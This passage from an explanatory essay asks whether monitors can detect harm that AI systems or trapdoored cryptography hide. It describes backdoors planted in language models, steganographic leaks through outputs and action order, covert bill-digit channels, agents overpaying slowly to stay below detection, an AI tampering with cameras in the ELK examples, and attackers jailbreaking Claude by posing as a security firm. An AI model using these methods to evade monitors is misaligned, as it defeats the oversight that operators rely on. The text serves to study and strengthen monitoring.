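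Monitoring a system in use therefore helps most when the monitor can compute the one correct output. Where a program needs random outputs, cryptographers have instead tried to remove any leak without having to detect it, by splitting the program into parts or re-randomising what it sends.

### Seeing the trigger without knowing the right answer

Machine-learning systems rarely have a specification that gives one correct output. If a bank could already compute the right decision on every loan application, it wouldn't need a classifier. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask what an observer can do without such a specification. They define a game with four steps:

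1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ that answers 0 or 1.
2. A referee draws a trigger $x^*$ at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a second function $f^*$ that gives a different answer on $x^*$ but disagrees with $f$ on at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. A defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

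The defender can study the complete program, the input and the output. The task would be easy with a trusted copy of $f$, because the defender could run that copy on the input and compare the outputs.

The trigger must be random. Suppose a payment program blocks one stolen card and accepts all others, and a thief who has that card alters the program to block a different card instead. When the stolen card goes through, an observer sees a program that blocks one card and accepts another, just as when a genuine program processes an honest customer's card. The observer cannot work out which card the program was supposed to block, even with unlimited computing power. The game avoids this problem because the attacker has to choose $f$ before learning the trigger.

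With this condition, a defender can succeed if the functions are simple enough to learn from examples. The defender runs the program on random inputs and trains a new function on its answers, which take the place of the missing specification. If the new function disagrees with the program on the input in question, that input is probably the trigger. The defender repeats the process with new examples and takes a majority vote. This works because the training examples are unlikely to include any input on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ. If they differ on one input in a million, 1,000 examples have less than a one in 1,000 chance of including such an input.

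Some defences are much faster. A decision tree reaches its answer by checking bits of the input one at a time. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random and the original and altered trees differ on at most one input in $2^{60}$. At least one of the trees must then check 30 or more bits on the trigger. If each tree has 1,000 possible endpoints, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of needing that many checks. The defender can therefore flag any input that needs 30 or more.

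However, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for programs in general if one-way functions exist and indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Indistinguishability obfuscation is an efficient way to scramble programs so that the scrambled versions of any two programs with the same size and behaviour look alike to any efficient examiner.

In their proof, $f$ is a scrambled pseudorandom function that returns one bit. The attacker builds $f^*$ from a modified key, which gives the right answer everywhere except on the trigger, and adds the wrong answer for the trigger separately. The proof links the two through an intermediate program that uses the modified key but contains the right answer for the trigger. This program behaves exactly like $f$, so the scrambling hides the difference between them. Replacing the right answer with the wrong one then gives $f^*$.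 An efficient defender can't notice this change either, because the modified key contains no usable information about which bit is correct. The defender can therefore do only negligibly better than guessing, even with the trigger, the output and all the code.

The proof relies on a function whose right answer nobody can predict without the original key. Many real decisions are more predictable. Suppose the bank has an older, trusted classifier that agrees with the new one's honest decisions 95% of the time, both overall and on applications the new one should refuse. If the bank flags every disagreement, it flags 5% of honest decisions and about 95% of fraudulent approvals, provided that the small alterations don't affect the older classifier. This gives the bank an advantage of 0.90 without an exact specification.

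Like the output-filter theorem, this result shows that an attacker can construct such a program, not that ordinary training produces one. An outside company that delivers a finished model might have planted such a backdoor, but an operator that trained its own model has less reason to expect one.

### What can an observer of a language model recompute?

A language model's outputs are random, and there is usually no specification of what a benign answer should be. But an operator can reproduce the randomness, because the program that selects tokens normally generates all its random numbers from one short number, called a seed. A second computer given the same model, prompt and seed should produce the same answer.

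*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses this to detect a tampered server that hides a model's weights in its answers. A trusted server recomputes the answers and looks for tokens that the genuine process would be unlikely to produce. The trusted server is therefore a kind of online watchdog, with the model and seed as its specification. In the paper's example, this check increases the time an attacker needs to steal a large model from about a day to more than 200 days.

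The recomputed answer is not always identical, because small rounding differences between computers can change a token. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested four models and found at least one mismatch in 41% to 87% of honest answers, depending on the model. By combining evidence across answers, they detected one form of tampering after a median of 6 to 14 answers, but they missed some slower leaks in runs of 250 answers. Such leaks might be too slow to steal a whole model but could still reveal a password. The operator also needs to control how the program chooses its seeds, since *Steganography Without Modification* (2026) shows that the choice of seed can carry a message.

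Recomputing an answer on a trusted server shows that it came from the right model, but not that it is benign. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no protection if the model's intended behaviour is to reveal its own weights. Nor does it protect against a backdoor trained into the weights, because the trusted server responds to the trigger with the same harmful answer as the server it is checking.

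Such backdoors are a practical concern. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) cites evidence that about 250 malicious documents in the training data are enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. It also cites experiments in which backdoors survived safety training, and training against adversarial inputs sometimes hid them instead of removing them. Its own experiments evaluate audits in which the auditor can only send prompts and read answers, using models with a hidden loyalty to a particular person or group.

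A monitor can still catch a backdoor of this kind if the answer is recognisably harmful. For example, a 128-bit trigger might make a coding assistant write a command that deletes a company's backups. Tests would almost certainly miss the trigger, but a monitor that blocks such commands would stop this one without having to identify the trigger. However, even a monitor that sees both the trigger and the answer may fail if the harm is in a hidden message, as in the output-filter theorem.

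For some tasks, the operator can specify what counts as a correct answer even though many answers would qualify. For example, a program can check every step of a formal mathematical proof and reject an invalid one, whatever trigger produced it. But the model could still hide a message in its choice among valid proofs, such as in the variable names or the order of the steps, so Bellare and colleagues' danger of choice applies here too. The operator can limit how much the model can hide by requiring a standard form, which is easier for a sorted list than for a long proof or an essay.

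A record of use can also help after a monitor has missed a harmful output. If an operator later discovers that an answer did harm, they may be able to reproduce it from the saved prompt and seed. Engineers can then change the prompt piece by piece to find out what triggers the behaviour, instead of searching $2^{128}$ possibilities. If the backdoor is non-replicable, they might still be unable to create a new trigger, but they would have one working example.

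## Has undetectable harm of this kind occurred in practice?

Some cryptographic products have put their users at risk in ways that nobody could detect by examining the products' outputs. The best-documented cases involve random numbers. When a browser connects securely to a website, the two computers send some random numbers openly and use other, secret ones to make encryption keys. Anyone who can calculate the secret numbers from the open ones can read everything sent over the connection, even if all the numbers look random to everyone else.

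### How Dual EC works

Dual EC is a pseudorandom generator from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US cryptographic standards, adopted it in June 2006. It uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding $s$ copies of a point $P$ gives the point $sP$. Computing $sP$ is fast even when $s$ is 256 bits long, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find $s$ from $P$ and $sP$.

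The standard specifies two points, $P$ and $Q$. The generator's state is a secret number $s$. At each step, the generator outputs the x-coordinate of $sQ$ without its first 16 bits and takes the x-coordinate of $sP$ as its next state.

Because the number of points on the curve is prime, there must be some number $d$ for which $P=dQ$. Anyone who knows $d$ can multiply the output point by it:

$$d(sQ)=s(dQ)=sP$$

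The x-coordinate of the result is the next state, which determines all later output. The number $d$ is therefore a trapdoor, a secret that makes an otherwise infeasible calculation easy. The 16 missing bits leave 65,536 possible x-coordinates, about half of which belong to points on the curve, and the right one can be identified with a little more output. Shumow and Ferguson, two Microsoft cryptographers, presented this attack in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90* (2007). They tested it with a $Q$ of their own, and 32 bytes of output were enough every time.

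A designer can make such a trapdoor by picking a random number $e$, setting $Q=eP$ and calculating $d$ from $e$. An honest designer would instead pick $Q$ at random without learning $d$. Both methods produce every possible $Q$ with the same probability, so nobody can tell from $Q$ which one the designer used. An examiner with unlimited time could calculate $d$, but still couldn't tell whether the designer had known it.

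### A measurable bias and a hidden trapdoor

Dual EC also had a flaw that anyone could measure. In March 2006 the cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen reported that its output was slightly biased. Two months later, *Cryptanalysis of the Dual Elliptic Curve Pseudorandom Generator* (Schoenmakers and Sidorenko, 2006) described a stronger test, which counts the points on the curve whose x-coordinates end in a given 240-bit block. The average count is 65,536 for random blocks and 65,537 for blocks from Dual EC. The averages differ because Dual EC is more likely to output a block that more points share, as *The Twisted Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator* (Mui, Tang and Walsh, 2025) proves under mild assumptions.

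The count typically varies by about 256 from block to block, so a single block is almost no help in telling Dual EC output from random output. With 4,000 blocks, Schoenmakers and Sidorenko's test flags about 60% of Dual EC samples and 50% of random ones, an advantage of 0.10. An ordinary PC needed two and a half hours to test each sample. Mui and colleagues estimate that about a million blocks would make the test reliable.

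Because of this bias, Dual EC fails the usual definition of a pseudorandom generator. But the bias appears for any choice of $P$ and $Q$, including an honest one, so a monitor that measured it would learn only that a product used Dual EC, not whether anyone holds the trapdoor.

A trapdoor doesn't need the bias either. Mui and colleagues designed a variant that switches between two related curves, chosen so that every possible x-coordinate belongs to exactly one of them. Under their assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish its output from random bits, but a designer who knows the secret relation on one curve can predict the output after reading four blocks on average.

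Shortening Dual EC's output at each step, for example from 240 bits to 176, would have fixed both problems. Someone who knew $d$ would then have had to guess 80 missing bits instead of 16. Schoenmakers and Sidorenko pointed out that a shorter output would also make their test impractical, but NIST kept the longer one.

### From suspicion to withdrawal

Several people noticed the trapdoor before Shumow and Ferguson made it widely known. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces an email exchange from October 2004 in which John Kelsey of NIST asked where $Q$ came from. Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, replied that $Q$ was in essence the public key for some random private key. He added that the NSA had rejected another way of generating $Q$ and had not allowed him to discuss the idea publicly. By January 2005, two cryptographers at Certicom had described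 the trapdoor in a patent application, which became public in July 2006, but few people noticed it.

Shumow and Ferguson said in 2007 that they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door. They had shown only that the designer could have kept $d$. That November, the security specialist Bruce Schneier publicised the finding in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, which treats the trapdoor as a much more serious problem than the bias. NIST replied to him that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers or ever would, and it kept Dual EC in the standard. The lack of evidence was weak reassurance, because neither the points nor the output could have provided any.

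The evidence came from files leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, and reported on 5 September 2013 by the New York Times, ProPublica and the Guardian. According to the New York Times, classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST immediately advised against using Dual EC. NIST (2014) then removed it from the draft of a revised standard, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence, and published the final version without it the following year.

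By the time of the leak, dozens of commercial software libraries included Dual EC. It was the default generator in RSA Security's BSAFE library, and Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the company $10 million under a deal that set this default.

The value of $d$ for the standard's points was not public, so Bernstein and colleagues, working with other researchers, tested the attack on several libraries using points for which they knew $d$. With 16 processors, they recovered the generator's state from a connection made with one version of BSAFE in under three seconds. Another version took about an hour. These tests show what someone who knew $d$ could have done, but not whether the NSA ever read anyone's traffic this way.

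### The Juniper incident

Juniper Networks sold NetScreen devices, which organisations used to run virtual private networks (VPNs), encrypted links across the public internet. In 2008 Juniper added Dual EC to the devices' operating system, ScreenOS, with its own $Q$. In 2013, after the Snowden reports, Juniper assured customers that a second generator processed Dual EC's output before use. That processing would have blocked the attack, because the attacker needs the raw output.

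In *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016), Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues reconstructed the program from the software on the devices and found that the second generator never ran. Two routines shared a counter, and one set it to 32, the value at which the second generator's loop in the other was supposed to stop. The devices therefore sent out raw Dual EC output. The same 2008 release also lengthened the random number that a device sends openly at the start of a connection from 20 bytes to 32, and the attack is impractical with fewer than about 26.

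In 2012 someone replaced the $Q$ in Juniper's source code with a different point. Dual EC has only one correct output for a given starting state, and the new $Q$ changed it, so the intruder also had to change the expected answer in a self-test. A tester with a trusted copy of the old answer could have caught the alteration, just as an offline watchdog catches a program that gives wrong answers to ordinary inputs.

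Juniper distributed the altered software for more than three years. An internal code review found the change, and the company announced it on 17 December 2015. Outside researchers then compared the altered software with the repaired version and saw that the essential difference was the value of $Q$.

*Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, an updated account of the same research, concludes that the devices' outputs before and after the change were cryptographically indistinguishable. Anyone who compared two versions of the software could see that a number had changed, but someone who had only the altered version would have found what looked like an ordinary point on the curve.

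To confirm that the attack worked, Checkoway and colleagues bought a NetScreen device and installed a $Q$ for which they knew $d$. They could then decrypt a VPN connection using only a recording of that connection.

The intruder presumably knew $d$ for the new point, but the researchers could not establish who the intruder was. Juniper has not explained how it chose its original $Q$, so someone may already have been able to read the traffic between 2008 and 2012. Juniper's first repair only restored the old point. The company agreed to remove Dual EC only after the press covered the researchers' findings.

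### Harm without a visible act

Juniper's advisory warned customers that there was "no way to detect that this vulnerability was exploited". The attack is passive decryption, in which an eavesdropper copies encrypted traffic and decrypts it elsewhere. Because the eavesdropper sends nothing to the victim's device and alters nothing in transit, the device's records are the same whether or not anyone has read the messages.

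A monitor that sees only those records therefore can do no better than guess which connections were intercepted, even with unlimited computing time. In this respect, passive decryption is harder to detect than the trapdoor. The owner can find an altered $Q$ by reviewing the code, but cannot learn from that review which messages someone has read.

Juniper's announcement disclosed a second piece of unauthorised code, a fixed password that gave anyone who knew it control of a device. Its use was easier to observe than that of the first, because an attacker had to connect to the device and log in, which the owner could at least try to record.

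Repairing the software also doesn't protect traffic that someone has already recorded, because an eavesdropper with $d$ can decrypt it years later. People may notice if the eavesdropper eventually acts on what the messages say, which is relevant to the broader argument that harm must involve observable actions. But the loss of privacy already harms someone whose medical records or legal advice a stranger has read.

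### Primes with a hidden structure

Someone can also hide a trapdoor in a prime number. Many systems for exchanging keys and signing messages use a large prime $p$, and their security depends on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find $x$ given a number $g$ and the remainder of $g^x$ after division by $p$. The number field sieve solves this problem using two polynomials that share a root modulo $p$, meaning a number at which both polynomials give a multiple of $p$. It is much faster if the polynomials have unusually small coefficients.

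Finding such polynomials for a given prime is usually infeasible, but a designer can choose them first and calculate the prime from them. In 1992 Daniel Gordon described how to do this without making the prime look special. A toy example uses $f(x)=x^2+1$ and $g(x)=2x-5$. The second polynomial is zero at $x=5/2$. Putting $5/2$ into the first and multiplying by 4 to clear the fraction gives $5^2+2^2=29$, which is prime. Modulo 29, both polynomials have the root 17. Someone who sees only 29 doesn't learn which polynomials the designer chose.

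Fried, Gaudry and colleagues carried out the attack on a 1024-bit prime in *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* (2016). Creating the prime took 12 core-hours (a core-hour is one hour's work by one processor core). The main computation took about 400 core-years over two months on university machines. After that, they could break an individual key in about 80 minutes. A computation for a 768-bit prime without a trapdoor had recently taken about 5,000 core-years, even though longer primes normally make the problem much harder.

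An examiner can quickly check whether a given polynomial $f$ is the hidden one, but there are slightly more than $2^{80}$ candidates. At a billion checks a second, trying them all would take about 38 million years. Fried and colleagues looked for a shortcut and found none, but did not prove that none exists. Their evidence is therefore weaker than a reduction from a problem cryptographers believe to be hard.

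Experts had underestimated this threat. Most speakers at a 1992 conference panel thought an undetectable trapdoor of this kind would be difficult to build. With the 512-bit primes under discussion and the algorithms of the time, a designer had few polynomials to choose from. Longer primes and better algorithms later removed that obstacle.

The researchers held the secret polynomials and published them, so their work was a demonstration and not an attack on real users. They also searched more than two million primes from real systems for poorly hidden polynomials and found only a few such primes, whose special form was already obvious. Their search would have missed a well-hidden trapdoor. A designer can rule out this kind of trapdoor by deriving the prime from a published random seed, which the US signature standard recommends but doesn't require.

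### Kleptography

Adam Young and Moti Yung developed the theory behind such attacks in 1996 and soon named it kleptography, the use of cryptography to steal information from cryptographic products. In their model, the attacker puts a public key into a product and keeps the matching private key. The product's outputs look normal to every efficient observer. Someone who takes the product apart may discover the attack but still cannot use it without the private key.

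Dual EC fits this description, with $Q$ as the public key and $d$ as the private one. The researchers who studied the Juniper software fully understood the attack, but they could decrypt traffic only after replacing $Q$ with a point of their own. A trapdoored prime works similarly, with the prime public and the polynomials secret, but the protection is weaker because an attacker with enough money could break a 1024-bit prime without the polynomials.

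After the Snowden disclosures, Bellare and colleagues studied replacement encryption programs, which Yeh (2025) classes as a variation on kleptography in *SoK: Kleptographic Attacks*. But anyone who took one of these programs apart could also use the attack, because the program contains the surveillance agency's key.

Kleptography with a public key needs stronger assumptions. *A Formal Treatment of Backdoored Pseudorandom Generators* (Dodis, Ganesh and colleagues, 2016) proves that generators with a trapdoor are equivalent to public-key encryption schemes whose ciphertexts look random. Given such a scheme, a saboteur can build a generator that encrypts its next state under the saboteur's public key and outputs the result. Everyone else sees random-looking strings, but the saboteur can decrypt any one of them and predict what follows. Conversely, a sender can use a generator with a trapdoor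 to encrypt a bit, sending a string from the generator for 1 and a truly random string for 0, and only the holder of the trapdoor can tell them apart.

People designed all of these trapdoors, and no AI system was involved, so the cases are no evidence that training would lead an AI system to create one unprompted. They are also little help in estimating how common such attacks are. The public learned of the NSA's role through a leak and of the Juniper change through a code review, and people may still be relying on other products with similar trapdoors that nobody has exposed.

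## Must harm eventually show itself in observable actions?

Someone who secretly reads a company's encrypted traffic may leave no trace on its devices. If they then use what they have read to empty the company's bank account, the company will notice. The main argument against undetectable harm generalises from this contrast:

1. Harm is a change in the world, such as a missing payment or a patient who gets the wrong drug.
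2. Hidden content changes nothing until a person or machine decodes it and acts on it.
3. That act has effects that benign conduct would not have had.
4. Someone who observes those effects could therefore notice that something is wrong.

The Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI alignment, gives one of the clearest versions of this argument in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, a post about AI systems that might falsify the measurements people use to judge them. The post calls the idea that a human rebellion could succeed in the modern world and leave no trace "kind of insane." Defenders could install many redundant sensors and study how each one might fail. They would only have to judge whether a set of recordings might be the result of tampering, which doesn't require a sensor that reliably detects a rebellion, and they could treat anything odd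 as a reason to stop.

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) measures hidden content by how much it helps a reader who can decode it. Suppose two readers receive the same message and only one can decode any hidden content. If the message helps that reader more than the other on some task, the difference in their performance shows that the message contained hidden content. The paper calls this difference the steganographic gap. Measuring it requires a reader who can decode the message and a task for which the hidden content is useful, but it doesn't require knowing what innocent text would have looked like.

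### What the world adds to an output

Watching what happens can give an observer information that more computation cannot. Harm that stays hidden from every efficient monitor has to depend on something the monitor lacks, such as a key or more computing time. Someone or something has to supply it, and an observer in the right place might see this happen or see the result. For example, the recipient of a time-lock puzzle might solve it, find an instruction to buy a restricted chemical, and place an order. Anyone who reads the order can see what the recipient is buying without solving the puzzle.

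This part of the argument is sound, but it shows only that someone could notice the harm in principle. An operator needs an observer who can see the act, recognise it as harmful and respond in time to limit the damage.

### Acts out of the monitor's sight

An AI company can record what its system sends, but usually not what the recipient does next. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) starts from an example that the computer scientist Butler Lampson gave in 1973. A customer gives confidential data to a service program, which sends a bill to the program's owner. The owner is allowed to see the bill but not the data. The program could leak some of the data through the exact amount of the bill, and a customer who can judge only whether the amount is roughly right wouldn't notice.

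Lampson advised reducing the capacity of any such channel that cannot be removed. Schroeder de Witt argues that this may not reduce the harm if the program and the owner can both work out which fact matters most. For example, the program might end the bill in an even digit if the customer seems likely to default on a loan, and in an odd digit otherwise. If the digit is even, the owner, who also runs a lending business, turns down the customer's loan application. The channel has carried only one bit. The customer sees a plausible bill and, some weeks later, a refusal that could have had many causes, but does not see the owner use the bill to make the decision.

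A capacity limit works better when the harm depends on a large amount of data. At one bit per monthly bill, a million-bit medical file would take more than 80,000 years to leak. For facts that fit into a few bits, someone has to watch for the consequences instead. Schroeder de Witt notes that this works only if the consequences can be observed early enough to prevent the harm.

An operator who runs both the sender and the recipient is better placed to detect harm. In some multi-agent systems, the AI agents pass each other internal numerical states instead of text, so a transcript leaves out much of what they exchange. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) proposes recording each of these states together with the recipient's next public action, under a shared identifier. A monitor can then check whether certain states shift the recipient towards harmful actions, even if nobody can read them. A recipient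 that waited before acting would be harder to catch, because its next action might be harmless and the harmful one might follow hundreds of messages later.

Some harm involves no further act. Someone who reads private messages through a trapdoor like the one in Dual EC may never do anything that reveals the eavesdropping.

### Acts that look ordinary

The results on hidden messages also apply to a monitor that watches actions instead of text, because Hopper and colleagues count actions and pauses as documents. An agent that normally checks eight folders in a random order could therefore hide a message in the order it chooses.

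The agent cannot in this way hide an effect that an efficient program can measure. If it sends money to the wrong account, anyone with the transaction records and a list of the right recipients can detect the transfer, regardless of any message encoded in its timing.

Small effects take longer to detect. Suppose a purchasing agent favours one supplier and overpays by 5 dollars per order, while honest prices vary from order to order with a standard deviation of 100 dollars. The operator knows what honest orders cost on average. Over $N$ orders, chance moves the average price by about $100/\sqrt N$ dollars. The overpayment is three times as large as this after 3,600 orders, by which time the company has lost 18,000 dollars. If the agent overpays by only 2.50 dollars, reaching the same level of confidence takes 14,400 orders, and the loss is 36,000 dollars. In general, for an overpayment $s$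 and a standard deviation $\sigma$, the loss by the time of detection is

$$s\times\left(\frac{3\sigma}{s}\right)^2=\frac{9\sigma^2}{s}$$

The more cautious agent steals more before it is detected from the averages, but it needs four times as many orders. The operator can respond by comparing each order with that day's market price. If this halves the unexplained variation, the loss before detection falls to a quarter.

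This kind of harm is computationally distinguishable from honest conduct, because each order gives the operator a small but real advantage in telling the two apart, and that advantage grows as orders accumulate.

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes a case in which the pattern of requests revealed more than the individual requests did. Attackers used Anthropic's Claude model to try to break into the networks of about thirty organisations, and succeeded in a small number of cases. They divided the work into small technical tasks and told the model that it was helping a legitimate security firm with defensive testing, so single requests could pass as ordinary work. Their sustained activity led to detection in September 2025, and Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts. The attackers hadn't hidden anything cryptographically,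 so the case doesn't test the hardness results. It supports the claim that harmful conduct leaves a pattern, but the pattern emerged only after some of the attacks had succeeded.

### Low stakes and high stakes

How much a late detection costs depends on how much harm each act can do. Suppose an AI agent that handles refunds for a shop sends 50 false refunds of 20 dollars a day to an accomplice, and the shop finds the shortfall when it checks its accounts after 14 days. If $h$ is the harm per act, $a$ the number of harmful acts per day and $d$ the number of days until detection, the loss in dollars is

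$$L=h\times a\times d=20\times50\times14=14{,}000$$

Weekly checks would halve the loss, and daily checks would reduce it to 1,000 dollars. The shop doesn't have to recognise any false refund when the agent sends it.

Now suppose the same agent can delete all the shop's customer records and their backups, and that losing them would cost 50 million dollars. A single deletion causes the entire loss, so detecting it within a second doesn't reduce the loss. The formula fails here because it assumes faster checks can reduce the number of acts before detection, $a\times d$, towards zero. Once the agent has acted, that number is at least one and the loss is at least $h$.

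In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and only the average behaviour over a long period matters. If an AI system starts to behave badly in such a situation, its developers can collect new data and retrain it before anything irreversible happens. He treats handling catastrophes as a separate problem.

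In his formal definition, $\rho$ is the largest difference any single decision can make, and $k$ is the number of decisions made before the developers can deploy a model trained on the latest data. Their product, $\rho k$, limits the damage the system can do before retraining. If the refund agent makes 1,000 decisions a day, none of which can lose more than 20 dollars, and retraining takes 14 days, then $\rho k$ is 280,000 dollars, even if every decision is bad. If one decision can lose 50 million dollars, the limit is 700 billion dollars, which is too high to be reassuring.

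Christiano wants the total shortfall over $T$ decisions, compared with an aligned model, to grow no faster than $\rho k\sqrt T$. The average shortfall per decision would then shrink at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$. Bounds of this kind are provable for convex problems, in which training cannot get stuck at a poor solution. For neural networks, which are not convex, Christiano offers only a plausibility argument.

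This approach gives the operator more time but doesn't help them recognise harm, and retraining can't correct harmful decisions that nobody identifies. Christiano's derivation first assumes that the developers can calculate the value of each decision exactly, then explains why they would have to settle for less. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change has to happen in small pieces over thousands of days. Even there, he writes, things could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand.

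Operators can often limit how much harm an agent can do. If a shop keeps backups its agent cannot reach and delays every deletion by a week, it can cancel a deletion that would otherwise be irreversible. A limit on daily refunds reduces $h$ and $a$ before anyone detects anything. Such measures don't work for every kind of harm, though, because an operator cannot undo the disclosure if its agent publishes a secret.

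Ball and colleagues go further and say that we can ultimately judge how harmful an output is only by carrying it out in the world. If that were true of every output, observation would always come too late to prevent the first instance of harm. But the first instance can often be small. In their example of a business plan that subtly excludes certain clients, a company could try the plan at one branch for a month and see who lost service. The trial would probably miss harm that takes years to appear or that depends on a recipient who acts only once the plan is in force everywhere. If an act cannot be tried on a small scale, a monitor has to decide beforehand whether to allow it.

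### Which rules can a monitor enforce?

Independently of the cryptographic results, Fred Schneider worked out in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) what a monitor can do if it watches a program step by step and halts it when the next step would break a rule. The monitor sees only the steps of the current run, not the program's future steps or what it would have done in other circumstances.

Schneider proved that this kind of monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property. In computer science, a safety property is a rule that some specified bad thing never happens, and the bad thing need not be dangerous in the everyday sense. Such a rule must meet three conditions:

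- It judges each run by itself, because the monitor never sees the other possible runs.
- If a run breaks the rule, no later step can put this right. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a violation pass in the hope that a later step will repair it.
- Every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps, because the monitor has to halt the program at some point.

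One of Schneider's examples is the rule that a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. If it has, the monitor halts the program before it can send a message.

A rule that every customer who pays must eventually receive service is not a safety property, because a monitor can never declare a violation. However long a customer has waited, the service could still come. Adding a deadline of ten seconds makes the rule a safety property, but the monitor still cannot enforce it, because halting the program does not stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) therefore distinguishes between actions that a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe.

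Harm by omission has the same structure. Suppose an AI system in a hospital reads patients' vital signs and has to alert a nurse when they become dangerous. If it sends no alert, a monitor has no act to block, and halting the system would still leave the nurse without an alert. A second system that reads the same vital signs could raise the alarm, but it would then be doing the first system's job as well as monitoring it.

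Schneider's theorem assumes the monitor has as much computing time as it needs, so a faster monitor would face the same limits. A monitor also needs good definitions. The rule against sending messages works only if the monitor recognises every way an agent can send one, including by varying the length of its pauses. The monitored program must also be unable to alter the monitor or the information the monitor receives.

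### Secrecy depends on runs that never happened

Secrecy fails Schneider's first condition because it cannot be judged from one run. If a program holds a secret bit equal to 1 and outputs a 1, it may have revealed the secret or tossed a coin. The run looks the same in both cases. Whether the program leaked the secret depends on what it would have output if the secret had been 0, and that run never took place.

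*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops a general theory of such rules. A hyperproperty is a rule about the whole set of runs that a program could produce. Every rule about the flow of secret information that the paper examines is a hyperproperty and cannot be reduced to a rule about single runs. The same is true of some rules unrelated to secrecy. For example, a company may require an average response time below one second across all runs, and one slow run doesn't show whether the program meets this requirement.

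The argument from observable action has a serious gap. Leaking a secret is harmful, but a program can do it through an act it might also have performed innocently. Even with a complete and accurate record of the run, an observer may be unable to tell whether the program leaked anything.

An observer who can arrange additional runs can detect more violations. One strict version of secrecy requires that two runs with the same public inputs always give the same public outputs, whatever the secrets are, so a pair of runs is enough to expose a violation. Clarkson and Schneider prove that if every violation of a rule can be exposed with at most $k$ runs, then checking the rule is equivalent to checking an ordinary safety property on $k$ copies of the program running side by side.

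An operator could apply this idea to an AI agent by running two copies with the same prompt and the same random seed, giving one the real customer's file and the other a fictitious one. If the agent's public messages are not supposed to depend on the file, any difference between the two copies' messages is suspicious. The method is less useful when the agent needs the file to do its job, because the messages should then differ. The operator must also control the seed. If each copy makes its own random choices, their messages will differ anyway, and a leak could be hidden in those choices.

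Two runs of a system aren't always enough to expose a leak. In one of Clarkson and Schneider's examples, a system splits a secret into $k$ shares and outputs one share per run, so exposing the leak takes $k$ runs. If the rule has to cover any number of shares, no fixed number of runs is enough.

A monitor that sees only one run can still guarantee secrecy by enforcing a stricter rule, such as Schneider's ban on sending messages after reading a file, if the ban covers every channel. But the ban also blocks every harmless message after that point, and an assistant that could never write an email after opening a document would be of little use.

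### When the sensors are wrong

All of these methods assume that the record of events is accurate. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case in which it may not be. An AI system controls the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plans whose predicted videos look good. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and a plan that stops a thief could produce the same video as one that lets the thief take the diamond and then feeds the camera a picture of it.

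Christiano and his co-authors recommend installing more sensors, perhaps with cameras that watch each other, but they don't want to rely on this. Whether it works depends on how sophisticated the AI system's plans are. They also think it would be dangerous for people to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) describes how several improvements could fail. If a defender hid some sensors from the AI system, the system could find them or infer their locations from the defender's past behaviour. In an extreme case, it could build tiny machines that replace every object in the room with a convincing fake and imitate the result of any experiment. The system could also tamper through experiments it suggests.

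Another proposal is to look for plans that resemble visible tampering. If a plan secretly replaces the camera's picture, a slightly altered version might produce an obviously false picture and reveal the tampering. The Center's counterexample uses a hash, a short fingerprint of data that changes unpredictably if the data change. The system first installs a device that cuts the system's power unless the hash of the system's next 50,000 actions equals a preset value, so any small alteration to the plan shuts the system down instead of producing visible tampering.

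These are worst-case constructions, and the post claims only that such failures are possible. Anyone who saw a system build an army of machines or attach a switch to its own power supply would have good reason to stop it. The counterexamples apply only if nobody becomes suspicious during the preparations, which are much harder to hide in a well-guarded building than on a computer that the AI system controls. The Alignment Research Center raises a more general problem when it discusses the rebellion that leaves no trace. If "the evidence" means whatever ends up in a data centre, a successful rebellion could erase it afterwards. The argument from observable action therefore works best before an attacker has succeeded.

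Instead of adding sensors, people could ask the system whether the camera shows what really happened. The system presumably has to represent the tampering internally to predict the false picture. Training it to report what it represents is difficult because people can reward correct answers only when they know the answer. In those cases, a system that reports what it represents gives the same answers as one that predicts what a human observer would conclude. Their answers differ only when the sensors fool the human, which is when people need an honest answer.

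In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training method that relies only on feedback about a system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. They say this also applies to systems without goals, such as Bengio's proposed Scientist AI. The theorem doesn't show how often training would go wrong, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine a system's internal workings.

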